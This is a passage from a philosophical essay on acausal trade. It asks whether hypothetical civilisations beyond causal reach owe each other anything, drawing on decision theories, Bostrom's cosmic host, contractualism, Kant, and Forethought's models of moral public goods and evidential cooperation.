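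Whether the bargain is good also depends on which earlier state of ignorance the Healers judge it from. If the Artists' chance of evolving was *p*, the bargain was good by the Healers' values when 100*p* exceeded 1 − *p*, or when *p* was above about 1 per cent. Someone who knew the comet's orbit would have put *p* at zero long before the impact. Someone who did not know that the planet would form might have put it at one in a billion, with similar odds for the Healers, and would have had to consider a billion other civilisations as well. No Healer ever occupied any of these standpoints. To apply UDT, the Healers need a reason to prefer one standpoint, and nobody has yet found a convincing reason.

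Agents can still insure each other against events that have not happened yet. If a referendum next century will decide whether a civilisation pursues art or the relief of suffering, supporters of both exist now, and each side can promise to leave the other something if it wins. Armstrong allows two other exceptions, both involving real parties with something to gain. If somebody had simulated both possible civilisations beforehand, the simulations could have struck a deal, and an agent unsure whether it was one of them might benefit from agreeing. And if a large network of existing agents enforced such deals, complying would be in an agent's interest.

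*You're in Newcomb's Box* describes a god called Prometheus who creates only those people who, he predicts, will take one box when offered two with $100 in each. A person facing the boxes already exists whatever they choose, so they can take both and gain an extra $100. Under UDT, a person who values existing should take one, because that policy made them much more likely to be created. One commenter replaces taking one box with horrible self-mutilation, and taking both with receiving a million dollars, and says the sane choice is still the million.

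The post then suggests that evolution is a kind of Prometheus, and that we should repay it by having as many children as possible. The comments refute this fairly easily, as its author hoped somebody would. Evolution does not predict anyone's choices. Our ancestors had children, and deciding not to have our own does not make that less likely.

### If every possible world is real

Bargains with the comet's victims would make more sense if the Artists had evolved after all, in a different world. According to modal realism, a view David Lewis defended, they did, because every possible world really exists. Bricker (2014) explains in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* that on this view merely possible people are as real and concrete as we are, and differ from us only in that they have no spatial, temporal or causal connection to us. Armstrong accepts that if this were true and we cared about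 those worlds, we would want to make deals with them. He sees no philosophical difference between another possible world and a part of our own that we cannot affect, so the bargain would be ordinary acausal trade.

The physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe, in which every mathematical structure also exists physically, including universes with quite different laws, would have a similar effect. Dai suggests treating this as the default setting for decision theory, partly because we can't rule it out. An agent would then try to improve whichever parts of mathematics depend on its choices. Dai adds that an agent might care about mathematical structures directly, which would be a strange preference but would not require them to exist physically.

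Neither view has any observational support, and Bricker reports that modal realism at first drew "incredulous stares" from other philosophers. Its ethical consequences may be a bigger problem for a trader. The philosopher Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about an evil here if the same evil must occur in some other world anyway. Lewis replied that this troubles only especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good wherever it occurs. But acausal trade depends on people caring about what happens everywhere, so Lewis's reply is little help to a trader. If every possible world exists, there is a world where the Artists relieve suffering and another where they don't, whatever the Healers do.

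A trader can avoid this result by giving some worlds more weight than others. The Healers' choice could then be evidence that the Artists help in worlds with a large share of the weight. Physics supplies such weights for the branches in quantum mechanics but not for Lewis's worlds, and in Dai's proposal the weights are part of what the agent cares about. A civilisation could therefore make almost any possible partner important or unimportant by changing the weight it gives that partner's world. Without weights, it could not dismiss No-mega, since worlds containing No-mega are as real as worlds containing Omega.

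Modal realism would not make every absent partner real either. Suppose Omega had looked up the trillionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, it is even in every possible world, so no possible world contains a player who is paid because it is odd. *Disentangling four motivations* finds it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds, though it mentions that Omega may have set up the same game in some other world with odd and even reversed, so the player's policy would still matter there.

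### Is a model of a mind a partner?

A sceptic may object that nobody can trade with a mind just by thinking about it. The Healers have to model the Artists to find out what they would do. If the model is detailed enough to be conscious, the Healers have created a mind in their own region, which they can speak to, help or hurt. How they should treat it is a question about the ethics of creating minds. If the model is not conscious, it is just a calculation and has nothing to gain from a bargain.

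This objection fails when the Artists exist, because the Healers are then trading with the Artists themselves, not with the model. The Healers can use the model to predict what the Artists will do. Like a weather forecast, this prediction is about something outside the computer and can turn out to be wrong. The Artists gain from the art whether or not the model is conscious. The model does not need to be a simulation either, because programs that cooperate by mathematical proof predict each other without running each other.

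The objection is much stronger when the Artists do not exist. The Healers might still model the planet without the comet and learn, correctly, that its inhabitants would have kept the bargain. But they would have only that prediction, and no one would receive the art. If the Artists are merely conceivable, the model can't even be right or wrong about them, because they are whatever the Healers' description makes them. The Healers can describe a mind that would reward them for making art just as easily as one that would punish them for it, so they set the terms of the bargain themselves when they choose which mind to model.

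Conscious models do give the player in Nesov's game a new reason to pay. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega predicts the player's choice by simulating them and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. A player who hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real player or the simulation. Paying causes Omega to give the real player $10,000 if they are the simulation, and costs them $100 if they are real. The expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, which is again $4,950, and this time even a follower of CDT can accept the calculation.

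The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real player to have the money. *Disentangling four motivations* points out that Omega could simulate someone who reasons in the same way but wants something else, such as staplers instead of paperclips, and who would gain nothing by paying. A less detailed simulation, which would take less computing power, might also choose differently from the real player. Omega would also have to lie to the simulation about the coin, although the example depends on Omega's honesty. And the reasoning doesn't apply if the comet has killed the Artists, because they would have to exist to simulate the Healers.

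### Does a possible mind have a claim on us?

Suppose the Healers could now create the Artists from a description. Do the Artists have a claim that they should?

One argument against treating minds that may not exist as trading partners is that merely possible people do not exist, so nothing can be better or worse for them, and we can't wrong them by leaving them uncreated. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, reject this argument because they think it would also imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. If they are right, it may be possible for existence to be better for a person than never existing.

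A claim also needs a holder who could press it or waive it. The Artists may have strong claims to decent treatment if the Healers create them, but if the Healers create nobody, no one has been denied anything they were owed. This holds even though the Artists would have created the Healers if the comet had missed. Bob can ask for his $100 because he spent it, whereas the Artists gave up nothing and relied on no promise.

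Such claims would also be impossible to honour. If a hundred independent accidents, each with two possible results, determined which civilisation arose on the Healers' planet, there were about 10<sup>30</sup> possible histories. Many of the civilisations in them would have been willing to make the same bargain as the Artists. The Healers could not create them all, and sharing one region among them would leave each with almost nothing.

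The Healers may still have good reasons to create the Artists. The Artists' lives might be worth living, or existing civilisations elsewhere might want such minds to exist and be willing to give something in return. A follower of UDT might also create them as part of a policy. But none of these reasons means that the Healers owe the Artists anything. Modal realism doesn't change this, because if it is true, the Artists already exist in their own world, and the Healers could only create other minds that resemble them.

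## Does such influence create obligations?

The Healers owe nothing to Artists who never existed, but suppose the Artists do exist beyond the horizon and the two civilisations' choices are correlated. Someone who says the Healers "ought" to make art for the Artists might mean that it would serve the Healers' own aims, that it would be morally good, or that the Healers owe it to the Artists. These claims are easy to confuse. A shopkeeper may give correct change only because honesty pays. A donor has a moral reason to give to charity, but no particular charity can complain if the money goes elsewhere. A borrower owes money to a lender, who can demand it or cancel the debt.

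### Self-interest, morality and debt

The argument from self-interest runs as follows:

1. The Healers care about suffering in places they can never reach.
2. Their decision to make art is evidence that the Artists relieve suffering.
3. A rational agent counts such evidence when it chooses.
4. By the Healers' values, the suffering they can then expect the Artists to relieve matters more than the effort the art takes.
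5. So the Healers have a reason to make art.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) deny that such evidence should count, and the correlation may be too weak to make the trade worthwhile. "Self-interest" is a slightly misleading name, since the Healers aim to help others. Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges after which both sides think the world is better or their moral obligations are better met. But the reason to trade still depends on getting something in return. The same reasoning can even count against promoting one's own moral views. Treutlein points out that someone who campaigns for their values gains evidence that others elsewhere are campaigning for different ones, so the efforts may cancel out.

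A moral reason needs a different argument:

1. Less suffering is morally better, wherever it occurs.
2. The Healers' decision to make art is evidence that there is less suffering overall.
3. An agent has a moral reason to do what is evidence of a better outcome, even if the act does not cause that outcome.
4. So the Healers have a moral reason to make art.

The two arguments can support different acts. Suppose a civilisation loves blood sports and would relieve 100 units of suffering if the Healers staged fights that caused 1 unit. The argument from self-interest would favour staging the fights if the Healers' choice raised the chance of that relief by more than 1 percentage point. Many moral theories would forbid it, because the Healers would be hurting some people to help others.

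"The Evidentialist's Wager", by MacAskill and colleagues, addresses how people who are already altruistic and morally motivated should pursue their aims when they are unsure which decision theory is true. It therefore does not show that self-interest creates a duty either.

The best argument that the Healers owe the Artists something is probably an argument from fairness:

1. The Artists have given something up to relieve suffering.
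2. The Healers have accepted this benefit.
3. Anyone who accepts a benefit that others made sacrifices to provide owes them a fair share of effort in return.
4. So the Healers owe the Artists some effort.

The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended versions of the principle about fair shares. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replied with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, where each resident spends a day playing records and telling stories. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days but never agreed to take part. Nozick thought this person did not have to give up a day when their turn came. The case for an obligation is even weaker for the Healers. They value what they have received, but they have not accepted it, since they can't detect it, stop it or move away from it.

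The Healers also can't easily know whether the Artists gave anything up. Suppose the Healers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the Artists helped if the Healers make the art, and a 40 per cent chance if they don't. Refusing to make the art would then give the Healers evidence that the Artists did nothing and are owed nothing. Refusing to repay an ordinary loan gives the borrower no evidence that they never received it.

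Trade may create special duties between partners. Ó Laoghaire, writing about trade between states, notes that duties to tackle severe poverty do not depend on trade, but that some questions of justice are hard to explain without asking what trading partners owe each other as partners. If the Healers and the Artists do trade, perhaps neither should take nearly all the gains, but that duty would not require them to trade in the first place.

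### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom looks for obligations in shared rules rather than in debts to particular partners. He first claims that there is probably a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of distant civilisations, simulators or a god, and humans might create one of its members.

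There may be places that the host does not control, either because they are too far away or because it chooses to leave them alone. Bostrom compares this choice to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, but might hold back out of respect for the child's autonomy while still hoping.

The host may still care what happens in these places. It may care about the people who live there, or one member may care because of how another will react. For example, member A might want us to behave well because member B models us and will do more of what A wants if it predicts that we behave well.

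The host can then influence us without reaching us. It can do things in its own region that we care about, and make them depend on its predictions of what we do. If we take this into account, we have a reason to act as it wishes.

Finally, the members of the host may come to share cosmic norms, rules of conduct that they follow and expect others to follow. This might happen because civilisations grow more alike as they advance, or because they coordinate by predicting each other. Even enemies can favour the same norm, as when two countries at war both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Bostrom concludes that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms, and applies this to whether and how soon humanity should build superintelligent AI.

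Each step is plausible, but it is less likely that all of them are true. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a host exists, and a 70 per cent chance each that it cares about regions like ours, that it can influence them and that its members share norms. The chance that all four hold is then about 31 per cent. These figures are invented, but even if the real ones were much higher, we would need a further argument that the norms bind us morally, and Bostrom offers three.

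### Could cosmic norms be part of morality?

Cosmic norms may partly constitute morality, in which case what is right depends partly on what they require. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) explains how this could be. On this account, a society's moral norms are the rules that describe how its members would praise and blame each other if we slightly idealised their attitudes. For example, an act does not break their norms if people condemn it only because of a simple factual mistake. Smaller communities, such as families, exist within larger ones, such as countries, and each can have its own norms. The cosmic host would be the largest community, and its norms would form a "higher morality".

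Bostrom compares our position to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will respond. But this reasoning depends on the senior manager's influence over the junior one, and a host beyond our horizon has no such influence on the people around us.

Idealisation raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* idealises people's attitudes only slightly, because the point of modelling norms is to anticipate how others will react. Critics who would forgive you only after a million years of reflection will still be angry with you now. The host's norms may be far more idealised than ours, and the host can't express anger or approval to us. Unless acausal influence is strong, the need to anticipate others' reactions gives us little reason to care about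 the host's norms.

Bostrom also considers whether this account lets the strong decide what is right, since powerful actors have more say in forming norms. He replies that the strong may care about the weak, and that norms protecting the weak may have become established for other reasons. He adds that if a society lived by "might makes right", its members might be using their word for "right" correctly, but the word would not mean what ours does, so their practices would have no bearing on whether might really makes right.

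This reply stops a brutal society's norms from overriding our moral judgements, but it may stop the cosmic host's norms from doing so too. If human usage fixed the meaning of "right", then a host with different norms means something different by the word. Cosmic norms could correct our judgements only if "right" already referred to something the host understands better than we do, and Bostrom's account of norms does not require that.

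### Guests, immigrants and experts

Even if cosmic norms are not part of morality, we may have ordinary moral reasons to respect other people's rules. Bostrom gives three analogies. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train and everyone else wants the window open, you should probably leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. A visitor should usually follow the rules of the house, however odd they seem. And a new immigrant may have a moral reason to obey the law, including mildly harmful laws that they had no part in making and could break without anyone noticing.

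The immigrant is the closest match to a civilisation that nobody can observe, but immigrants move to a place where other people live and benefit from its institutions. The visitor has accepted an invitation, and the passengers will feel the draught or the stuffy air. An isolated civilisation has not entered anyone's territory, and the distant minds will never experience what happens in its region. It is more like a householder who learns that someone on another continent would prefer the house to be green. That wish might be a reason to choose green if the householder had no preference, but it hardly creates a duty.

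The analogies are much better if we live in a simulation, because the simulator actually maintains the place where we live. But a simulator can also affect us directly, so we would not need acausal influence to explain the duty.

Bostrom's remaining argument is that the host may know more about morality than we do. If some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, is unlikely to be better at finding them than a typical member of the host. Bostrom admits that without messages from the host, we can learn its opinions only through our own thinking. He suggests imagining how a moral dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to minds that evolved differently, and keeping resources in reserve until we know more.

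This seems sensible, but it doesn't support a duty to the host. A patient has good reason to follow a doctor's advice but doesn't owe it to the doctor to get well. Agreement within the host would also be weaker evidence if its members agreed for reasons unrelated to moral truth. For example, if civilisations spread because they valued expansion, their shared belief that expansion is good would be weak evidence that it is.

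### Domination, indifference and ignorance

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an analysis from March 2026, examines how norms could form through contact, attempts to gain influence, or acausal coordination. It treats a norm as a standard that several parties understand, expect each other to meet, and maintain by mutual restraint or enforcement. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, the result is domination rather than a norm. Handing a wallet to a robber may be prudent, but the victim doesn't owe the robber the money.

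Inequality alone does not prove domination. Strong and weak countries both accept some laws of war, which restrain the strong as well. But if the host would not limit its own conduct for the sake of civilisations that could never force it to, our reasons to obey it would be purely prudential.

Many advanced civilisations may also not want to influence anyone. In the analysis, some might merge into their surroundings, hide for fear of attack, or stay dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Others might leave younger civilisations alone to preserve their diversity. If these civilisations outnumber the members of the host, it is unclear why the host's preferences should count for more than theirs. Leaving others alone could become a cosmic norm too, but that norm would give the Healers no reason to make art for strangers.

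We may be unable to find out what the norms are, but Bostrom offers some guesses in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*. He suggests that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, promote cooperation that benefits everyone, contribute resources to shared purposes, and be modest. The norms might even be summed up simply, for example as loving kindness. He suggests that rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed indoors is a way of cooperating with "the great unknown". *Acausal normalcy* also connects such norms with ordinary human kindness.

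These guesses are attractive mainly because decent people already agree with them. Cosmic norms that match ordinary morality give us another motive to do what we should do anyway. If the norms differ from ordinary morality, we would need to know what they require, but our guesses are least reliable in those cases. Bostrom thinks some investment is worthwhile if cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working. That is reasonable when the investment is rescuing a bee, but not when it means overriding the interests of people we know.

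### Is good news a benefit?

A more general objection is that an act can be good news for someone without benefiting them. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* (Greene and Levinstein 2020) describes a person who reads that people who take daily vitamins get less kidney disease. The vitamins do nothing. A genetic trait protects people from the disease and also inclines them to take vitamins. As in the smoking lesion case, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that is good news, here taking the vitamins, provided the person can't already tell whether they have the trait. Now suppose the person cares only about their child, who has inherited the trait if the parent has it. Taking the vitamins would be good news about the child's kidneys, but a parent who skips them to save money has not neglected the child.

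The medicine version of Newcomb's problem shows how this affects duties to particular people. Suppose eleven patients need the cure. Box A holds a dose for one of them, and box B holds doses for the other ten only if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone. If the agent takes B alone and finds ten doses, the eleventh patient dies and can fairly complain that the agent left a dose in box A. If the agent takes both boxes and B is empty, ten patients die, but the agent left no medicine behind. EDT still recommends taking B alone, because doing so is evidence that ten people will live instead of one. Even if that is the morally better choice, it is the one that leaves an identifiable person with a complaint.

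Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) can answer that the ten have a complaint too. If the agent's decision procedure had given a different output, the predictor would have filled the box. On this view, how the patients fare depends on the agent's choice rather than merely correlating with it. The objection is therefore strong against duties based only on correlation, but much weaker if FDT is right about what depends on a choice.

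Although the Healers cause their art to exist, it is also unclear whether it would benefit the Artists, who will never see it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger is cured long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit's wish has come true, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone better. Similarly, the art may make the universe better by the Artists' values without making the Artists better off. This is enough for a trade, but perhaps not for a duty to benefit them. The clearest beneficiaries are the people who live in the Healers' new society and those whose suffering the Artists relieve.

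### Doing one's part

Philosophers face a more familiar version of this problem when they ask why anyone should vote or stop buying factory-farmed meat, since one person's choice rarely changes the result. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers an American in a state where the better presidential candidate has more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, so one more vote will almost certainly make no difference. Even in a closely contested state, a vote has, on an optimistic estimate, a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. But a vote in the safe state is also evidence that similar people are voting in contested states. Under evidential decision theory, this can make voting a duty for someone who would have no duty to vote under causal decision theory.

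The paper accepts that this reasoning sometimes has odd results. For example, an undecided voter might choose almost at random but always end up backing the loser. Voting for the worse candidate would then be evidence that the better one will win, so EDT could require it.

Greene and Levinstein think EDT makes duties haphazard. In their example, Molly thinks Stephen would be the better president, but that he will probably win only if an economic depression is already coming. Her voting for him is then evidence of a depression, so under EDT she should not vote for him. EDT also gives her no reason to vote if she is certain that his other supporters will, because her vote is no longer evidence about theirs. Yet people who believe in doing their part think they should do it especially when others are doing theirs. Likewise, if the Healers somehow learned that the Artists had already relieved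 suffering, they would lose their evidential reason to make art just when the argument from fairness became strongest.

Greene and Levinstein combine consequentialism with functional decision theory (FDT). In one of their cases, Jimmy wants to buy a cola whose maker is poisoning people near its mines. His purchase alone makes no difference, but a boycott by everyone who reasons as he does might end the mining. On their view, he should consider what would happen if all similar decision procedures gave the same answer, and so he shouldn't buy the cola.

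This explains the duty well, but the explanation depends on who counts as similar. Greene and Levinstein let the theorist choose how much similarity to require, partly to match our moral convictions. That is reasonable for voting and boycotts, about which we already have firm convictions. We have none about civilisations beyond the horizon, so we can't use the theory to determine whether we have duties to cooperate with them.

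*One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, by Schwarz, argues that moral duty and evidential reasoning are incompatible. When consequentialists ask what someone objectively ought to do, they mean the act that would lead to the best result given all the facts, known or unknown. In Newcomb's problem, that act is taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains. So if the boxes hold moral value instead of money, a morally perfect agent could know that she ought to take both, even though that choice is irrational under evidential decision theory. The same conflict arises for any theory that recommends taking one box.

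A defender of EDT might reply that people often shouldn't do what is objectively best. A doctor may have to choose between three drugs, one that would partly cure a patient, one that would cure them completely and one that would kill them. If the doctor can't tell the last two apart, the partial cure is the right choice, though it is certainly not the best one. This reply only partly succeeds, because Schwarz's agent knows which act is best and the doctor doesn't know which drug is.

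Andrew Chignell makes a more modest use of EDT in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* (2022). He suggests that a Kantian argument may permit us to adopt, as a kind of moral faith, an evidential view of what it is to "make a difference". We should give up this faith if strong enough evidence turns up against it. Someone who already believes it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat may need such faith to avoid despair. This argument starts from a duty and uses it to support the faith, but to show that the Healers have a duty to the Artists, we would have to derive the duty from the evidential view.

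### What moral theories imply

Consequentialists judge acts by how good their results are for everyone, so they can recognise a moral reason to trade without thinking that anyone is owed anything. Whether they have that reason depends on the decision theory they adopt. Some might prefer to ignore everyone they can't causally affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes a problem with this for views such as average utilitarianism, on which the value of a change can depend on how other people are faring. Two people in different places who ignore each other could accept the same theory, have perfect information, and still produce a result that is worse from both perspectives than another they could have produced.

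David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) seems better suited to acausal trade. Gauthier derived morality from a contract for mutual advantage. Rational agents accept limits on the pursuit of their own aims because they do better when others accept them too. They cooperate with those they expect to cooperate, and not with cheats. We can apply this to the Healers' exchange, in which each side gives up 1 unit to provide 100. Let *r* be the share of civilisations that cooperate conditionally, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. Being a conditional cooperator then pays better than cheating when

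*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(99*r*)

Recognition has to be only about 2 per cent more likely than being fooled if half of all civilisations are conditional cooperators, but about twice as likely if one in a hundred is.

However, Gauthier's agents benefit from being cooperative because others can detect that they are. Nobody beyond the horizon can detect anything about the Healers, so the argument needs EDT or FDT to replace detection with prediction or similarity. The contract also gives no standing to anyone who can't contribute to it. A weak civilisation could gain a place if its choices were correlated with those of stronger ones, but its animals and powerless minorities might not. But Gauthier does not allow parties to improve their bargaining position by making others worse off, so a civilisation could not gain a moral claim by threatening to create suffering.

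T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not require mutual advantage. An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Because this test depends on what people could reasonably reject, not what they actually say, it may not matter that the parties can never communicate. *Morality Across Time* defends extending such a view to distant strangers and people not yet born.

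But unlike the Artists, future people will have to live with what we do. Scanlon holds that people can reject a principle only because of how it affects individuals. The Artists' complaint that the universe contains less art than it might is impersonal. Someone suffering in the Healers' own region has a much better complaint if the Healers make art instead of helping. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly argues that contractualists giving to charity should generally favour helping very poor people alive now over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has higher expected value. A large expected return spread over many uncertain civilisations would probably not outweigh strong claims at home.

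Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. This resembles superrationality but does not depend on correlation. Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect similar players to do the same, whereas Kant's test applies even if everyone else will cheat. Kant argued that we can't will a world in which nobody ever helps anyone, since we might need help ourselves. The Healers might similarly be unable to will that every civilisation ignore every other.

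This gives the Healers a moral reason that would hold even if every theory of acausal influence failed. But Kant's duty to help leaves people free to decide whom to help and how much, so the Artists in particular can't demand anything. They would still be eligible for help, since they can reason. Chignell (2020) explains in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* that Kant thought we have no direct duties to animals, which would exclude any distant minds that can suffer but not reason. Kant also held that doubts about success do not cancel a duty unless failure is certain. So if the Healers had a duty to begin with, uncertainty about whether the Artists exist would not excuse them completely.

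### Does control add to the duty?

A civilisation that controls its whole region can't claim that it lacks the power to help. It also loses less by helping than a smaller civilisation would. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, a civilisation with ten units that gives away a tenth of them loses about 4.6 per cent of the value it gets from them, while one with a billion units loses only about 0.5 per cent. Anyone who thinks we should help others when we lose little by it should therefore expect more of a civilisation with a large region.

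Greene and Levinstein's theory has a similar implication. In another of their examples, Umberto is deciding whether to have children, and believes there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of the people who reason as he does have them. Everyone in the group can follow the same rule, which is to have children only if they are among the third who want them most. Civilisations could likewise follow a rule under which those that can help most easily do the most. But such a rule only divides up a duty the group already has, so a small civilisation that has no duty to make art for strangers does not acquire one by growing.

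Control matters more for the minds inside the region. If nobody else can reach them, the civilisation in control is like the only swimmer near a drowning child, and it can't leave the rescue to others. It also decides what happens to them, so it is responsible for harm it causes or allows. These duties rest on ordinary causation and would exist even if nobody lived beyond the horizon.

Control also does not entitle a civilisation to keep everything it holds. Bostrom thinks cosmic norms might let each civilisation use some of its resources as it likes, but he thinks it should not insist on the division of influence it finds fairest. Each civilisation's influence might depend on the number of civilisations, how much energy each commands, or which came first. A civilisation can't work out its share without knowing which rule the others accept. It can more easily find out whether it took its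 region from someone else, and if it did, it owes something to those it displaced.

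## Which minds should a civilisation create or refuse to create?

A civilisation that controls its region decides which minds will live there, and some of its possible trading partners care about that decision. If it fills the region with minds that only it values, civilisations whose choices are correlated with its own probably do the same. All of them might do better by their own values if they created minds that others valued too.

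### A million owners

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a society with superintelligent AI in which each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. An owner can fill the galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with something that everyone values a little, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing people, and places almost no value on anyone else's copies.

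Let a galaxy of one's own copies be worth 1. If the owners act separately, they all make copies and each gets 1. If they all agree to create flourishing people instead, each gets

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

The result is a thousand times better by every owner's values, although nobody has become less selfish. The gain depends on the number of owners, since a thousand would gain nothing and a hundred would do better to keep making copies.

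Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, calls the flourishing civilisations a "moral public good", meaning something people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The term comes from Paul Christiano, whose *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth of a dollar to the noble. But if all thousand nobles give a dollar, each gets the equivalent of $10 for their $1.

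Made-to-order trades can't easily match these gains when values are linear, so that a second galaxy is worth as much as the first. Suppose two people each own a galaxy, and one wants pleasure while the other wants freedom. Even a design for both galaxies that was almost perfect by both their values would only double what each had. The Healers and the Artists gained a hundredfold because the Healers had little suffering left to relieve at home and the Artists already had plenty of art.

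The model assumes that copies are worth almost nothing to anyone but their owner, which is doubtful if the copies are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that computers could run conscious minds and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who wants more flourishing lives may therefore have reason to value a stranger's happy copies. If each owner values a galaxy of other people's copies half as much as a galaxy of flourishing people, making copies gives everyone about 501 units of value, and switching to flourishing people only doubles that.

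### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

In Forethought's larger case, ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. They can buy basic goods such as food and shelter, copies of themselves, or the shared good, all at $1 a unit. If a person spends *x* on basics and *y* on copies, and everyone together spends *g* on the shared good, the result is worth this much to that person:

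√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

A dollar spent on copies is worth 0.025, five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Basics have diminishing returns, and after the first $400, copies are worth more per dollar. Without coordination, each person therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

Suppose they all agree to contribute equally to the shared good. Each dollar a person gives up then brings $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar of copies. They all stop buying copies and cut their spending on basics to $100, because beyond that point the shared good is worth more to them.

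| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The jump from nothing to $99 trillion depends on the invented numbers. With the same values but only four billion people, each dollar given up would bring 0.02, and the shared good would get nothing. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people value private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion.

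The agreement is also hard to reach, because each person would like everyone else to pay while they go on making copies. Governments prevent this free-riding by taxing people, and Forethought looked for a voluntary alternative. One candidate is a contract that takes effect only if 90 per cent of people sign it. If a thousand people each value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own copies, a successful contract gives each signatory $9 of value for $1. But someone who expects enough others to sign can keep the dollar and still enjoy the result. In the equilibrium Forethought calculated, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value the shared good 0.001 per cent as much as their own copies, a successful contract would give each signatory $900 of value for $1, but it would almost never take effect.

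Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation to free-ride, but it lets one stubborn or confused person block the whole scheme. Advanced technology might make matters worse. If people could edit their own values, they could stop caring about the shared good before anyone asked them to pay for it. Everyone would have the same reason to do this, so the good would never get funded. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments able to tax.

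### Cooperation without taxes

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would remove the incentive to free-ride. An owner who keeps making copies should expect correlated owners elsewhere to do the same, so they cannot expect to enjoy a shared good that others have provided. This needs no government to enforce it. It also works for a single ruler who controls everything on Earth and has nobody here to make an agreement with, because the ruler's choice is evidence about what other agents across the universe choose. Under ECL, funding shared goods is therefore a much weaker reason to spread power widely.

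Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how many correlated agents share each kind of value. Let *S* be the number of agents who value the shared good, and *I* the number who share the decision-maker's private aims, with each agent counted in proportion to its correlation with the decision-maker. If the shared good is worth a fraction *m* as much as the private one, an agent should switch when

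*m* × *S*/*I* > 1

Forethought calls *S*/*I* the multiplier. Suppose a trillion agents value flourishing minds and their choices have a 1 per cent correlation with ours, while a million near-duplicates want copies of the same person and their choices match ours perfectly. Then *S* is ten billion, *I* is a million and the multiplier is 10,000. If *m* is one in a thousand, switching is ten times better than making copies. If the correlation with the trillion were only 0.01 per cent, the multiplier would be 100 and making copies would be better.

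This case needs much less correlation between minds with different values than most trades do. In the example, switching is worthwhile as long as our influence on each of the trillion is more than a thousandth of our influence on each near-duplicate, because the trillion outnumber the near-duplicates by a million to one. Forethought thinks the multiplier could exceed 10<sup>30</sup>, but its writers disagree about its size because they disagree about how often agents who decide alike also share private aims. In an infinite universe, *S* and *I* may both be infinite, and we would then have to compare how common the two groups are instead of counting them.

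Center on Long-Term Risk seems to contradict this, since it argues that the gains from ECL don't come from having many participants. It reasons that each new value system also needs attention, so everyone's share of the others' help shrinks. That is true of help tailored to each value system, because an agent serving three hundred of them will do less for each than if there were three. It does not apply to a good that satisfies all three hundred at once, and Center on Long-Term Risk recognises such shared priorities as one of the two main sources of gain, along with letting each agent do what it is best placed to do. Additional participants therefore increase the multiplier only if they want the same thing.

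A civilisation could easily deceive itself about which minds others want created. Center on Long-Term Risk uses "superrationalizing" to mean following a rule that secretly favours oneself while believing it is fair to all. Humans might decide that everyone wants happy, humanlike minds, even though other kinds of mind could have more joy or freedom with the same resources. By the same reasoning, a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would decide that everyone wants happy octopuses. Each would then use its region to create the minds it already favoured, and neither should expect the other to produce anything it especially valued.

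### People with fixed budgets

All this assumes that people buy more of the shared good when it becomes cheaper. But Forethought points out that many people today give away a roughly fixed share of their income, and rarely change that share when they learn that some charity does far more good per dollar.

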